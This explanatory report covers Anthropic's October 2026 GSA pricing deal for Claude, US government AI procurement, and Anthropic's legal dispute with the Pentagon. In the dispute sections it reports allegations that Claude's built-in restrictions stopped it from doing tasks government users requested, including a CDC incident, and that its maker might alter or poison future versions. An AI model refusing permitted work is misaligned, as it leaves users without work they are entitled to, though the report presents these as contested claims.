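# Anthropic's October 2026 agreement with the US General Services Administration: Claude at 40% off for federal, state and local government

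## How US governments buy AI software

On 27 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, announced an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), the US federal agency that negotiates contracts other agencies can buy from. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), government buyers get 40% off three Claude products and pay for what they use, with no minimum spend. The offer covers federal agencies and state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Until then, federal agencies had been paying $1 under an earlier offer.

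GSA agreed on a price at which other public bodies may buy Claude. The agreement is not itself a purchase, so each body still has to decide whether to buy, place an order and secure the funding.

### GSA and the Schedule

GSA is the federal government's landlord and central purchasing office. It reported in September 2026 that it manages about 360 million square feet of rentable space and oversees more than $126 billion in products and services under federal contracts.

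Much of the commercial software that agencies buy through GSA comes from the Multiple Award Schedule (the Schedule), a standing catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies order from. According to GSA (2026), it offers millions of commercial products and services from vetted contractors. Federal agencies are the main customers, but state and local governments can also order from certain Schedule contracts under a legal arrangement called cooperative purchasing. The Schedule is also called the "GSA Schedule", "MAS" or the "Federal Supply Schedule" (GSA, *MAS Ordering Quick Reference Guide*).

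The Schedule mostly saves agencies time. A software company's standard terms can conflict with federal purchasing rules, and someone has to reconcile the two before a department can sign. With a Schedule contract, GSA does this once. Agencies would ordinarily spend months negotiating their own terms for AI products, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025).

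Suppose a federal department wants Claude for its lawyers. GSA has already agreed on a price and terms with a company that holds a Schedule contract. The department's contracting officer (the official authorized to sign contracts for it) checks that the Schedule contract covers the product, gets quotes, and chooses the offer with the best value, which need not be the cheapest. The officer may also ask for a further discount. DAU's *Contracting Cone*, a guide from the Pentagon's school for purchasing staff, describes the Schedule price as a starting point. The department then issues its own order, receives the invoice and pays from its own budget.

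GSA recently simplified the procedures for ordering from its Multiple Award Schedule (MAS). *Updates to MAS Ordering Procedures* (Calhoun and Tekus, 2026) describes a rewrite that dropped formal evaluation plans and scoring, along with the separate procedures for supplies and services. Buyers must still show that an order is the best value.

Claude joined the Schedule on 5 August 2025, the same day as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. GSA presented the additions as part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Josh Gruenbaum, then head of GSA's purchasing arm, said GSA was looking for models that put truthfulness and accuracy first and were free from "ideological bias". From that day, federal agencies could order Claude on terms that already complied with purchasing rules. The very low price came a week later, through a separate GSA programme.

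### OneGov: one price, no obligation to buy

GSA launched that programme, OneGov, on 29 April 2025 to negotiate standard terms and governmentwide prices directly with technology companies (GSA, 2025). Agencies had historically bought software separately and through resellers, firms that hold the government contract and sell other companies' products. As a result, GSA argued, one agency could pay significantly more than another for an identical licence. In its *End of Year OneGov Update* (2025), GSA said the federal government should act "as one buyer" for common IT needs and reported 19 agreements in the programme's first nine months.

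GSA's new AI agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic let each company sell to every agency on one set of terms. Unlike an ordinary bulk buyer, GSA does not promise to buy a certain quantity in return for the discount. The companies offer it hoping that orders will follow.

An agency that prefers ChatGPT, or no chatbot at all, can ignore the Claude price without breaking any rule. GSA's *OneGov IT*, the programme's page for buyers, says agencies must still follow the normal ordering procedures, including obtaining quotes and documenting that they gave competitors a fair chance. A presidential order directs agencies to use central contracts for designated common IT needs, but that affects where they buy, not which product they choose.

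OneGov's savings are harder to determine. GSA advertises savings of 70–90% on software that agencies already use, but many of the 23 discounts it listed in August 2026 were smaller, including up to 64% for Broadcom's software, up to 43% for the identity-checking service ID.me and 20% for Microsoft's Azure cloud. The 40% discount on Claude is therefore on the low side for the programme, though the amount saved also depends on the original price.

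Resellers are still involved. According to the reseller Carahsoft, its Schedule contract was the only one through which agencies could order Claude for $1, and in late November 2026 GSA's *Buy SI* still directed agencies that wanted Claude to a reseller. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", GSA's current term for AI.) GSA calls this an intentional transition period, during which it will move more agreements to direct contracts with makers. It also argues that resellers will keep a role afterwards, because agencies rely on them for integration, logistics and compliance work.

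Many OneGov prices are also temporary. GSA calls them limited-time offers, and in December 2025 it asked companies proposing new ones to keep them open until at least 30 September 2027. The first AI offers ended in the autumn of 2026. An agency that relies on a product bought at a promotional price therefore has to plan for the promotion to end.

### Tokens and the three ways of charging

AI companies measure use of their models in tokens, which are units of text, each roughly a short word or part of one. They count both the tokens that go into the model (the question and any attached documents) and the tokens that come out. A quick question might use a few hundred tokens, while a program that has Claude work through an old code base file by file can use millions.

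The list price is the vendor's published commercial price before any discount. If a company listed a model at $10 per million tokens, a 40% discount would bring the price to $6. The discounted price rises or falls with the list price unless the contract also freezes the list price, so two agreements with the same percentage discount can lead to quite different prices.

Companies have sold AI to the US government in three main ways.

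- **Per agency.** One flat fee covers the whole organisation. In late November 2026 GSA was still listing Google's Gemini at $0.47 per agency. At that level the fee is a formality, and the company carries the cost of whatever the agency's staff do with the product.
- **Per user, or per seat.** The agency pays a fixed sum for each person with an account. In July 2026 Anthropic's standard price for its government product was $60 per seat a month, with limits on use and no further charges. A thousand seats at that rate cost $60,000 a month, whether or not anyone logged in.
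- **By consumption.** The agency pays for the tokens its staff and software use. The October agreement works this way, as does the one that OpenAI signed with GSA in September 2026.

Some products mix the methods. Anthropic's commercial product for large organisations costs $20 per seat a month plus a charge for tokens.

These methods differ mainly in who bears the financial risk of heavy use. The vendor bears it under a flat fee, and protects itself by limiting use or ending the offer, while the agency bears it under consumption-based pricing. GSA argues for the change on the grounds that the near-free offers had a temporary purpose. Laura Stanton, acting head of its purchasing arm, said in September 2026 that agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy acquisition, and that paying by use was the next step now that AI was entering their regular operations. Paying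 by use also means that an agency with few users no longer pays for idle seats.

The drawback is that the bill is hard to forecast. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, cites the analyst firm Gartner, which blames vendors for not being transparent about how they calculate and bill tokens. She also quotes Tracy Woo of Forrester, another analyst firm, who warned that a small group of heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost. Unpredictable bills are more awkward for a federal agency than for a company, because federal law forbids agencies to spend more than Congress has appropriated. GSA advises buyers to set usage limits and review consumption reports regularly.

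### FedRAMP and what data may go in

An agency that can afford an AI product still faces limits on the data it can put into it. Claude runs in the cloud, so anything an employee types or uploads leaves the agency's own computers. The federal programme FedRAMP authorises cloud services for government data, and GSA tells agencies that their cloud providers must have a FedRAMP authorisation or be in the process of getting one.

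FedRAMP has traditionally authorised services at three levels, which correspond to the harm that would follow if the data leaked, if someone altered it, or if it became unavailable. FedRAMP's *Important Considerations* gives the definitions:

| Level | Harm to the agency or to individuals if security fails |
|---|---|
| Low | Limited |
| Moderate | Serious, such as significant operational damage or financial loss, but not loss of life or physical harm |
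| High | Severe or catastrophic; typical of law enforcement, emergency services, financial and health systems |

Nearly 80% of authorised services sit at Moderate. High covers the government's most sensitive unclassified data, and classified material needs separate environments altogether.

The agency rates each system by how much damage a breach would do, then looks for a cloud service with adequate authorisation for that level. A press officer who uses Claude to shorten a published report puts very little at risk, but an investigator who asks it to summarise a case file with witnesses' names may be handling High data. The investigator would then need a product authorised for that level, and could not use a discounted product that lacked the authorisation.

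FedRAMP's rules are changing while agencies place their first orders under the new prices. In June 2026 FedRAMP published rules that replace the three levels with four certification classes, A to D. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) makes these rules mandatory for everyone from 1 January 2027. The rules also opened FedRAMP 20x, a newer route to certification, to cloud providers generally.

FedRAMP's explanations of the classes are not fully consistent. A July post, FedRAMP (2026), describes Class C as the replacement for the Moderate level. But in its guidance for agencies, FedRAMP tells them not to treat the classes as one-for-one substitutes for the levels, because a class describes how much security evidence a provider has committed to supply, not how secure the service is. Under that guidance, a Class C service suits most Low and Moderate systems, and some High ones if the agency adds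 its own protections. Agencies will still rate their own systems low, moderate or high. Anthropic also used the older levels to describe its products in October 2026, so they remain the practical terms for this agreement.

### The three Claude products

Claude Enterprise is Anthropic's commercial product for large organisations, including private companies. Claude for Government is a separate version that runs in a dedicated government environment with FedRAMP High authorisation. The Claude API lets an organisation's own software call Claude. A benefits office could use it to build a tool that sorts incoming forms, for example.

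The 40% discount applies to Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the API, but their security authorisations differ. Anthropic's *Claude for government* recommends Claude Enterprise only for government work that does not require FedRAMP authorisation. An agency with more sensitive data has to use Claude for Government or reach the API through an authorised cloud provider.

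## August 2025: Claude for $1

On 12 August 2025, a week after Claude joined the Schedule, GSA announced that all three branches of the federal government could get Claude for $1. Anthropic had already promised federal teams "unique pricing" in *Federal government departments and agencies can now purchase Claude*, its announcement of the Schedule listing. The $1 offer covered Claude for Government and Claude for Enterprise, now called Claude Enterprise. GSA did not list the Claude API among the products.

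### The terms

Executive agencies could order immediately through the Schedule. Congress and the courts make their own purchasing decisions, so GSA offered them the same terms "pending their approval" and told them to order through their own contracts. GSA still listed both as eligible a year later, but this does not show that either placed an order.

Within the executive branch, the offer targeted civilian departments. The Pentagon had a separate contract with Anthropic, according to Washington Technology's *GSA and Anthropic ink deal for Claude AI across all government branches*.

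GSA promised each agency "up to a full year" of access, but access was to end on the same date no matter when an agency signed up. *GSA OneGov Initiative*, a buyers' guide from Carahsoft, the reseller that took the orders, gave 10 August 2026 as the last day of both the offer and access under it. An agency that signed up in February 2026 could count on only about six months. GSA later moved the date, eventually to 31 October 2026.

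The terms also restricted models more than the announcement had. GSA had promised Anthropic's "frontier models", its most advanced ones, with continuous updates. Carahsoft repeated the promise but limited buyers to "Haiku and Sonnet base models only". These were Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, so the limit excluded Opus, the largest.

Anthropic also agreed to provide technical support to help agencies fit Claude into their work. GSA did not specify how much.

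### One dollar per what?

Accounts of the offer differ on what $1 bought, but those from 2025 consistently gave the price as $1 per agency. GSA's announcement listed "Access for $1 Per Agency", and MeriTalk, a trade outlet, reported the same unit that day. Carahsoft's guide has "Price per organization", which is the best evidence of the three because agencies ordered through Carahsoft.

By August 2026, however, GSA listed Claude at "$1 per User" on its OneGov page. The same page listed ChatGPT at "$1 per Agency", so GSA had not switched to per-user wording for every product.

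Press reports then used the new unit too. Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, learned of the extension from an update to GSA's page and called it a "$1 per user deal". Robles (2026), in *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month*, used the phrase the same day, and Wilkinson, who writes for the same outlet as Will, repeated it in October. These reports probably all rely on GSA's page, so they add little evidence beyond it.

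The offer began at $1 per agency, but it is unclear whether it stayed that way. GSA may have changed the unit when it first extended the offer beyond 10 August 2026, or the listing may be wrong. The listing includes no explanation, but the contract terms in force in 2026 would settle the question.

The difference is small for a department's budget. A department with 60,000 staff would pay $1 in total on one reading and $60,000, at $1 per user, on the other. The same accounts would cost $43.2 million a year at Anthropic's standard government price of July 2026, $60 per seat a month, so even $1 per user is a discount of more than 99.8%.

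### The rival offers

Anthropic was matching a price that OpenAI had set six days earlier. GSA announced ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency on 6 August, and Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had made their own offers by the end of September.

| Company and product | Announced in 2025 | Price | Original duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | 6 August | $1 per agency | One year, plus 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models |
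| Anthropic, Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | 12 August | $1 per agency | Up to one year, ending 10 August 2026 |
| Google, Gemini for Government | 21 August | $0.47 per agency | Through 2026 |
| xAI, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast | 25 September | $0.42 per organisation | 18 months, to March 2027 |

An agency could have bought all four for $2.89. Google's end date is less certain than it appears in the table, because by February 2026 GSA was listing it as September 2026.

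The packages differed more than the prices did. Google offered the broadest one, with enterprise search, image and video generation, the research tool NotebookLM and ready-made AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks). OpenAI offered training and a user community for government staff. xAI promised engineers to help with installation and an "upgrade path" to subscriptions that had higher usage limits and were aligned with federal security standards.

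Anthropic's offer was open to Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch, whereas in February 2026 GSA listed OpenAI's as open to the executive branch only. Anthropic's offer also included a product that agencies could use for FedRAMP High work. ChatGPT Enterprise received a FedRAMP authorisation only in early 2026, at the Low level, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*.

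### Why GSA and the companies wanted the deals

Stanton later explained that GSA saw the deals as a trial period. Lawrence Hale, a senior official in GSA's IT purchasing office, told FedScoop in early 2026 that the agency had deliberately put time limits on the deals, which were meant to lower the barrier to entry and let agencies try new capabilities at low risk. An agency ordinarily has to justify a large software purchase before it knows whether its staff will use the product, and a $1 fee removes most of that problem.

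GSA also made a political argument, again citing the AI Action Plan. Its acting administrator, Michael Rigas, called the Claude agreement proof that the United States was setting the standard for how governments adopt AI.

Anthropic described its motive as public service. It wrote in *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of the U.S. government* that it was removing cost barriers so that the government could use the same AI as the private sector. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said the government should not have to choose between capability and affordability.

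The companies also had commercial reasons. *LLMs on sale*, a commentary by the analyst firm Constellation Research, attributed the prices to "headline risk", the danger of bad publicity, and to a race to gain users at any cost. It put the federal civilian workforce, a large group of potential long-term customers, at about 2.25 million. The low prices also carried a risk for the companies, because a large private customer such as Walmart could cite the government's price to demand a discount.

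FedScoop wrote that prices seemed to fall with each deal as the companies undercut one another, and that technology executives had spent months trying to improve relations with the White House.

### The lock-in objection

Critics objected almost immediately that the price would rise and that agencies would by then find it hard to leave, a problem usually called vendor lock-in.

Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, made the complaint formally through his company, Ask Sage, which helps organisations work with AI products and so had its own business at stake. On 15 August 2025, Ask Sage filed protests with the Government Accountability Office (GAO) against the OpenAI and Anthropic deals. The GAO is Congress's audit office and also rules on disputes over federal contracts. In Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic*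 (2025), Chaillan called the agreements one-year deals "with no clear understanding of year two, three, four or five."

The protests went well beyond lock-in:

- **Price.** Chaillan argued that federal rules require the government to pay catalogue or market prices for commercial products, with room for volume discounts.
- **Scope.** He said the dollar bought only the user interface, and that agencies would still pay regular fees to reach the secure AI models.
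- **Security.** He said the products were commercial versions that had not gone through FedRAMP. This was a fair criticism of ChatGPT Enterprise at the time, but not of Claude for Government.
- **Resellers.** Ask Sage pointed out that GSA had launched OneGov to deal directly with software makers, yet had signed these agreements through Carahsoft.

GSA did not respond to Washington Technology's request for comment. Ask Sage soon filed a third protest, against Google's offer, on the same basic grounds, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025).

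On 18 December 2025, GAO dismissed the protest over Claude and the matching one over ChatGPT without ruling on whether the complaints were right. GSA had created both offers by modifying Carahsoft's existing Schedule contract, and GAO does not review how an agency administers a contract it has already awarded. GAO also found that Ask Sage was not an "interested party" because it had not bid for the contract itself, according to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025).

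Mike Horton, acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation until November 2025, told FedScoop that an agency builds its infrastructure and working methods around a product while it is nearly free. He said that when the price later goes "from $1 a year to being a million dollars a minute", removing the product takes too much time and effort.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, made a more careful version of the argument in a March 2026 paper. According to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), she thinks the deals may not technically tie agencies to one product, but people stay with it out of habit because moving their projects and routines to another tool is tedious. She also argued that agencies had the most bargaining power before renewal, and noted that federal purchasing rules include a warning about companies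 that enter with prices below cost.

### The replies

GSA has said publicly that OneGov does not create lock-in. It argues that agencies can still choose their products, and that software makers and resellers still compete for orders. Hale added that GSA would look at demand, performance and market conditions before deciding what to do when the offers expired.

Greg Barbaccia, then the federal government's chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he did not expect renewals at $1. He expected the companies to show agencies their usage and what it cost to provide, which would give both sides a factual basis for negotiating.

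Felipe Millon, head of government sales at OpenAI, said the company could quote prices to individual agencies and that the largest agencies would probably pay less than commercial customers, but he gave FedScoop no estimates. FedScoop asked the other AI companies with OneGov offers the same question and received no answer before publication.

Critics had also complained that the companies were not covering the cost of connecting their products to agencies' systems. Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, replied that an agency paying full price for a licence would face the same integration and maintenance costs.

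GSA's strongest point is that it had several suppliers. An agency using both ChatGPT and Claude could drop one if its price rose too far, and its staff would already know the other. But agencies could have a choice of suppliers without knowing what any of them would charge in the second year, which was Chaillan's complaint. As late as August 2026, FedScoop found no renewal terms on Carahsoft's page for the Claude offer.

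### Who used it

The number of people who used Claude under the $1 offer is unknown. In May 2026 Birgit Smeltzer, director of GSA's Office of IT Products, said agencies had placed more than 120 orders under all the OneGov AI offers, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people. The 3.4 million figure counts everyone with access to any company's tools, whether or not they used them. Anthropic did not answer FedScoop's questions about its share.

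The low prices also do not explain all of the growth. According to GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026), agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, before any of these offers existed.

The best-documented case is the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the first agency to take up OpenAI's $1 offer. It gave all its workers ChatGPT in the autumn of 2025, and in December it also made Claude for Government available across the department. In the email announcing this to staff, which Alder obtained for *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*, deputy secretary Jim O'Neill encouraged them to use either tool, or to "ask both and compare the responses", and said they could work with minimal restrictions on the types of information they entered.

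O'Neill did not say in the email how HHS was paying for Claude. The $1 offer is the most likely explanation, since HHS had used OpenAI's equivalent, but Anthropic declined to comment and HHS did not respond to Alder's questions.

HHS withdrew Claude within months, after President Trump ordered agencies to phase out Anthropic's products. An anonymous employee of the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, told NOTUS that Claude was by far the most useful of the agency's AI tools, and that losing it would wipe out 18 months of work, including a year spent training reviewers to use AI. This is only one person's account, and the 18 months began before the $1 offer, so the low price cannot have created all of the staff's reliance on Claude. But the employee described a loss of training and established routines, which is the kind of barrier to switching that Horton and Tillipman had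 in mind.

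## February to October 2026: Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

When Anthropic signed the October agreement, the Defense Department was excluding Claude from its systems as a risk to national security. The agreement was still possible because the exclusion that survived in court covers only that department and its contractors. President Trump had also ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and GSA complied the same day. But a federal judge suspended that order in March 2026 and in August ruled against the agencies' compliance with it.

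### Two limits on military use

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude might identify a target and launch a strike by itself. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats this history and most of the negotiations that followed as undisputed.

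In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add limits of its own. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He cited two incidents. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said in a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to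 one of the limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that press reports Anthropic submitted to the court identified this operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He objected to using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare partly because Anthropic's testing had convinced the company that Claude was not reliable enough, and a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit because AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it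 preferred one. He also told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use its executive had asked about.

### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

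The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

On 3 March Hegseth signed a formal determination based on two separate laws, so the dispute later led to two court cases. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude from all their systems and told them to add the ban to their contractors' contracts. Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

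### GSA removes Claude, then restores it

On 27 February, the day of Trump's order, GSA announced that it was removing Anthropic from the Schedule and from USAi, its platform where agencies test several companies' models. GSA's administrator, Edward Forst, said the agency stood with the president in rejecting "attempts to politicize work dedicated to America's national security". The announcement did not mention OneGov, but Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that Gruenbaum said the same day that GSA had terminated that deal too. Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) adds that the termination ended the offer for Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch.

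GSA cited Trump's order and the administration's AI Action Plan. It had cited the same plan when it added Claude to the Schedule six months earlier. GSA made no complaint of its own about Claude's security or performance.

Other civilian agencies moved just as fast. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, the State Department told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended use of Claude pending further guidance.

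Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction, which barred the government from enforcing the ban while the case continued. On 3 April GSA withdrew its February announcement and restored Anthropic's earlier status, giving the injunction as its only reason. It said it would again offer Claude on the Schedule and in its own chat tool. As in February, GSA did not mention OneGov, but restoring that status would have included the $1 offer, which GSA was listing in August.

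Lin's injunction allowed agencies to buy Claude but did not require them to, and some bought it. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that the Federal Communications Commission placed orders for Claude in May and July, and quotes the Department of Energy's top IT official as saying that "everybody wants" Claude.

The government was also interested in Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April for defensive cybersecurity. Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it that month. News reports said that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, had begun using it.

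### The California ruling

On 27 August Lin decided the case itself, almost entirely in Anthropic's favour. She called the government's measures "illegal and baseless".

Lin's main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth and Trump had attacked the company's "arrogance", "rhetoric" and politics when they announced the ban. Michael's four-page memo justifying the designation listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company had become a greater risk. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the two limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance. She found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until the dispute became public.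 She also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting.

Lin also found that the designation failed under Section 3252 of the military procurement code. That law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if there is a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. Lin read this as covering covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

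The Pentagon also changed its account of the danger during the case. Michael first argued that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then argued that the company might poison a future version. According to Lin's order, many other IT suppliers could do the same.

She also found several faults in the procedure. The department's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The record contained no discussion of less drastic measures. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here".

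Lin held that GSA and seven other civilian agencies had acted unlawfully when they cut off Claude on Trump's order. She rejected the same claim against HHS, Veterans Affairs and three other agencies because the record did not show that their actions were final. She also rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by giving the order. Agencies, including the Pentagon, could still stop using Claude if they had lawful reasons.

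### "In tune", but still designated

Administration officials then gave different accounts of where Anthropic stood. On 2 September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had just appeared on stage with an Anthropic co-founder, told Bloomberg that the company and the government were "in tune together". The next day Michael posted that Anthropic "is still a designated supply chain risk" at the department and in the defence industry.

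Tillipman, the procurement law professor, told FedScoop that this "seems contradictory because it is". But Michael was right on the narrow legal point, since Lin had struck down the designation under one law and the designation under the other was still in force. His reference to the defence industry was more doubtful, because Lin had also struck down Hegseth's order that military contractors stop dealing with Anthropic. Simona Grossi, a law professor who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warned that mixed messages alone do damage, because other companies may avoid Anthropic for fear of becoming the next target.

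### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The other designation was made under section 4713, a provision of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 that lets the head of an agency bar a supplier from that agency's contracts and subcontracts. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, may review such a decision, so Anthropic had to bring a second case there. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a financial harm to one company, which it called "relatively contained", against having judges manage military purchasing during a war.

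On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law defines supply chain risk more broadly than Lin had. Its definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny its use. The majority held that the definition requires no bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested.

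This made Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models much less important. Each new version of Claude has whatever behaviour Anthropic has trained into it, and the majority thought the Pentagon could not be expected to keep using an old version for ever.

The evidence of past refusals looks weaker in the California record. The incident the government cited there involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which in 2025 was using the commercial version of Claude rather than the government version. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem and that nothing suggested malice.

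Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", show that "manipulate" means deliberate and deceptive acts, and that Congress never meant it to cover a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, makes a similar complaint on behalf of technology companies in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

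### How both rulings can stand

The two courts ruled on different legal bases for the same exclusion:

| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | The same kinds of acts, plus extracting data or other manipulation |
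| Other measures reviewed | Trump's order to all agencies; Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | None |
| Result | Designation and contractor ban struck down; agencies barred from carrying out Trump's order | Designation upheld |

According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition. The rulings are compatible on the wording of the two laws, because an openly stated contract term can fall outside section 3252 but inside section 4713.

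The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it campaigned for AI regulation. The courts also disagreed about whether the Pentagon could wait until after the exclusion to hear Anthropic's side. Neither court has authority over the other, so both judgments remain in force unless a higher court or the full D.C. Circuit changes one.

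On 13 October, two weeks before announcing the GSA agreement, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even with no evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

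### GSA's proposed AI clause

The dispute began over a contract term, and GSA has been writing its own contract terms for AI. After companies objected to an earlier draft, GSA held a listening session with them and then, in June 2026, published a revised proposal. If a GSA clause required companies to allow any lawful use, Anthropic would face the Pentagon's demand again in its civilian contracts.

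The objections to the revised version were mainly about who is responsible for an AI model when several companies are involved in supplying it. GSA had received more than 75 comments by its August deadline, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The proposal would make contractors pass its obligations on to their suppliers. Nvidia pointed out that the publisher of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may have no relationship with the government and never handle its data. Such a publisher could not meet the obligations, so the clause would shut its models out of government contracts.

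Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, objected that it could not answer for the behaviour of models it does not control. It urged GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency has no authority to impose such a rule across the government.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, said many of its members could not meet three demands: to guarantee that a model is politically neutral, to stop its maker from having people review content, and to make the maker disclose as much of a model's intermediate steps as GSA wants. Companies also complained that the term "unbiased AI principles" was vague, and warned that they might seek government business outside GSA.

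These questions affect Claude too, because agencies buy it through resellers and can also access it through cloud providers. The clause was still a proposal when the comment period closed in August.

### Who can use the October agreement

Civilian agencies can order Claude at the October price, but this depends partly on Lin's ruling, which a higher court could still reverse. State governments were never subject to Trump's order, and California chose to buy Claude despite the designation.

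Hegseth's determination under section 4713 still bars Claude from Defense Department systems, and GSA's discount agreement cannot lift that bar. If Anthropic won a rehearing, the Pentagon could order under the agreement but would not have to. The NSA's reported use of Mythos suggests that the exclusion has not been complete in practice, but that use does not permit other military offices to buy Claude.

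The designation stops defence contractors from using Claude on defence contracts, as MeriTalk reported in April, but Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic is no longer in force. An engineering firm that works for both the Navy and the Department of Energy can therefore use Claude on its Energy project but not on its Navy project.

Companies may find it difficult to keep the two apart. Trade associations told Lin's court that some of their members had already built Claude's work into the products they sell to the government and did not know which rules applied. Some companies may find it easier to stop using Claude entirely. Before the March injunction, one Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for its contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency that the designation did not cover.

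## August to October 2026: the $1 price runs out

Agencies that went back to Claude after the March injunction soon faced another deadline. As of August 2026, the $1 offer was due to end on 30 September, the same day as the near-free offers for ChatGPT and Gemini. GSA had not announced what any of the three would cost afterwards. FedScoop asked it several times about renewal and got no answer.

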